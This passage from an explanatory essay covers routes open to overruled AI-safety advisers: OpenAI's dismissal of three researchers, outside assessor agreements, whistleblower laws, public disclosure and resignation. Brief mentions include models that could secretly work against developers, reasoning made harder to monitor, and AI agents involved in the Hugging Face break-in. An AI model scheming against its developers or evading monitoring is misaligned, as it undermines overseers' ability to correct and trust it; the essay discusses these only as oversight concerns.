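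The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. It told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

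Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of the Information article, which they said had undermined their own work on limiting such designs. They said that OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had followed the rules in force at the time. Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

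The letter asked OpenAI to avoid making its models harder to monitor, to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, but it did not ask for their jobs back.

The researchers published the letter on 8 October, and OpenAI's research leaders replied on X the next day. In their statement, which Financial Express reproduces, they said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They insisted that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They agreed that the industry had to preserve its ability to monitor models, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The company had already told staff in a memo that it strongly agreed with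 the letter's recommendations.

OpenAI later told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it didn't object to Wang having access to the inbox. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the access, and the company hasn't said what that was.

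None of this proves that the three leaked the designs, and Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. There is also no public proof that OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions. The company had let them criticise it openly. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, and Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. If OpenAI had wanted to silence them, it could have acted sooner, although a leak investigation may have given it a more convenient opportunity.

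Both accounts could be partly true. An employer can discover a real breach and punish it more harshly because the employee has been troublesome. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who had done the same things. If several engineers had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would look much stronger. OpenAI questioned others about the leak, but what it found on their phones is not public.

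OpenAI has fair reasons to say little. It normally keeps employment disputes private, and a detailed account might reveal the secret it was trying to protect. But it has told the public there was a worse breach without describing it, so the three can't answer the accusation. They also wrote that colleagues were hearing rumours about a board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

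Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he isn't a neutral witness. Current employees have said almost nothing in public. They may be afraid, think the dismissals were justified, or not want to discuss a personnel matter. Still, employees who don't know which conversation led to the dismissals have good reason to avoid any similar one. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the rules the letter asks for.

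Members of Congress took up the case. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight. The word "whistleblower" is slightly awkward here because whistleblowers usually reveal something their employer wants to hide, while the three researchers say they revealed nothing confidential and talked to outsiders as part of their job.

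None of the three bodies they wrote to appears to have replied publicly, including the board committee.

### Taking it to an outside assessor

An outside assessor is an independent organisation that a company lets examine its models or records. It gives an overruled adviser someone who understands the evidence and doesn't report to the chief executive. OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4, according to its account of its external testing. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let assessors work inside their companies.

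Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October. METR's staff get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with them unless it falls into a few categories with a high risk of leaking. One of those categories is model architectures, the designs at the centre of the dispute at OpenAI. METR could still test how much of an existing model's reasoning people can read, but it might not learn that Anthropic was planning a model with less readable reasoning until the company had built it.

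Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to bring in evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi quotes the terms of those agreements at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's systems and safety work | Similar to an employee's, except for model architectures and some other secrets | Not stated in the Journal's report |
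| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | Versions of the model and records from that run | Not stated in the published summary |
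| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests, results and researchers, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded in the company, using Goodfire's own tools | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

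None of these agreements appears to let an assessor halt training or a release. An assessor who finds something alarming has to persuade the company or, where the terms allow, the public. Publication may also come too late, because OpenAI could release several models before Apollo finishes.

The assessors' questions are mostly about the models. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an overruled adviser would most want checked. METR had asked to examine internal incidents but was given a narrower job. The Transluce agreement comes closest to such a check, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with an assessment that includes how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce can compare what the testers recommended with what OpenAI did, it could find cases in which leaders overruled them.

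The three dismissed researchers think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's discussion happens, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. In the week he was fired, Balesni saw auditors bargaining with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise, and "nobody had a good answer".

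OpenAI says it is trying to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and it calls these agreements a first phase. Its worry about leaks is reasonable, and Anthropic also keeps its designs from METR. But an adviser at OpenAI would now need courage to tell an assessor anything outside the agreed scope, because the company dismissed two of the three, who say this was partly for talking to outside organisations. An agreement could solve this by stating that any employee may report a safety concern to the assessors' staff.

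Outside assessors have influenced companies before. Anthropic kept training an early version of Claude Opus 4 after Apollo advised against deploying it. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident had a less direct effect. It helped persuade Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, to resign with a public warning, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed pacing. The report probably wasn't the only reason, because the break-in had already frightened people.

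Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an overruled adviser can quote the companies' public promise but gains no rights from it.

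Illinois's audit law is stronger in principle because it legally requires an outside check, which a company could otherwise withdraw. Whether audits help an adviser depends on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether Tarn followed its own policy, they could truthfully report that the chief executive received the advisory group's recommendation and exercised her right to reject it. They would be more useful if they interviewed the group's members without managers present and read the recommendations she rejected.

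### Reporting to a regulator

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and to whom. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
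| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Their managers, colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, directors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public under certain conditions |
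| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger | Managers, federal officials or Congress |

California's protection is strong for those it covers. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A developer also can't use a contract to stop covered staff from reporting to the attorney general.

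But many advisers fall outside it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's well-being council warned about lonely users and minors, which doesn't fit that definition, and its members aren't employees. An outside assessor's staff aren't covered either. (An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager, but an executive who overrules good advice usually hasn't broken a law.)

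The three dismissed researchers, for example, probably count as covered employees, and telling a board member or senior executive about a dangerous design might be a protected report if the danger was specific enough. Talking to Greenblatt was not a protected report. If they sued, OpenAI could argue that it would have fired them for those conversations whatever they had said to its executives, and a court would have to see the evidence that the company has kept private. There is no public sign that any of them has sued.

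EU law protects more people. Its whistleblower directive covers someone who goes public if, for example, the authorities failed to act on an earlier report in time or the public interest was in imminent danger. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025, and the directive's protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also promised not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about serious risks. It is less clear how much this helps a safety researcher in San Francisco, because courts in EU member states can't easily get someone there their job back.

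U.S. federal law protects some reports indirectly. For instance, an employee who believes a company is misleading investors about safety can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous, and that the company has been honest about it, has no obvious federal law to rely on.

A regulator can demand documents, which an overruled adviser cannot do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI that month. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he says in his complaint that the company sent back a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. An insider who wrote a rejected recommendation could help in this situation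 by telling investigators that it exists, when it was sent and who answered it.

Bonta sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, including misleading people about its safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a court to order the company to change how it develops and tests models and to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found. No court has tested the allegations.

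If Bonta wins, a judge could require safeguards that OpenAI's own advisers had failed to obtain. But he sued four months after the break-in, and a verdict could take years. His case also arose from a public disaster, so it doesn't show that a regulator would act on an adviser's warning before anything had gone wrong. The lawsuit probably didn't cause OpenAI's agreements with assessors, which the company signed on the day he sued but had been negotiating for weeks.

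Other regulators may follow California. Several state attorneys general are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models, and some members of Congress have proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

### Going public

Advisers who speak to the press or post on social media can reach investors, customers and politicians within hours. They also take the greatest legal risk short of leaking a secret, because most have signed confidentiality agreements and the Californian law doesn't protect disclosures to the public.

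OpenAI used to require departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Reporters exposed this in May 2024, and Altman later said that OpenAI had removed the clauses that month so that employees would feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This is one of the clearest cases of publicity changing an AI company's conduct, though it changed an employment contract rather than a decision about a model. The company also had little to lose by giving up the clauses once they were public.

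In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining that people who wanted to speak up had no whistleblower protection. They argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksander Madry*. SB 53, which took effect a year and a half later, protects some of the people they had in mind. Senators also wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 to ask about its safety practices, but such letters have no force unless Congress is prepared to follow them with a subpoena or a law.

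People who speak out together are harder to punish. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition for governments to slow the whole industry. A company could dismiss three researchers much more easily than 394. But hundreds of people have to agree on what a petition requests, and an adviser who thinks one model needs six more weeks of testing can't expect a thousand colleagues to know enough to sign.

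An adviser can also argue publicly without revealing anything confidential. Balesni publicly promoted an industry-wide agreement to keep models' reasoning readable, and Pachocki openly shared the concern. Their shared public position may make it more embarrassing for OpenAI to build an unreadable model later, but it didn't protect Balesni's job.

### Resigning

Advisers who resign no longer have to defend a decision they think is wrong, and their resignation usually attracts more attention than a complaint from someone who stayed. But they lose their salary, any shares they haven't yet earned and access to the next decision. They must still keep the company's secrets, so they often have to criticise its culture without describing the case that made them leave.

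David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly before *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI usually releases a system, finds its faults and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

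Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from fields that already manage serious dangers, such as nuclear power and aviation. Mint reports that he also thought nobody should build much more capable systems until researchers could establish that those systems would behave safely when unobserved. He doubted that companies would do this unprompted. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside. It adds that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone.

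OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company was strengthening its test environments, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. The board's Safety and Security Committee doesn't appear to have responded.

Robinson is a well-placed witness because he saw 12 launches from the inside. But news coverage of his essay doesn't describe a particular recommendation that executives rejected, so it isn't evidence that they overruled him. He also led the writing of the public reports on how safe those models were. It would help to know which of the 12 reports, if any, he now thinks were too reassuring, and whether he said so before the launch.

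Earlier resignations had mixed results. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticised its priorities. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team he had led with Sutskever and moved its work into other research groups. Eleven days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. It may already have been planning the committee, but the timing suggests that the criticism at least made an announcement more urgent. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" without saying exactly why he was leaving or what Anthropic should change. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Her essay gave the company a specific objection to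 answer.

A resignation can make the next decision worse. Suppose four of the seven people in Tarn's advisory group favour delaying Tarn 6, and two of those four quit in protest over Tarn 5. The chief executive fills both places with people who would release the model. The group now recommends release by 5 votes to 2, so she no longer has to overrule it.

Threatening to leave can be more useful than leaving, if the chief executive believes the threat and would find the adviser hard to replace. The threat works better if several advisers make it together. When nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022, the company paused its Taser drone project almost at once. But they were outsiders with careers elsewhere, so they had much less to lose by resigning than a safety researcher whose income and shares depend on the company.
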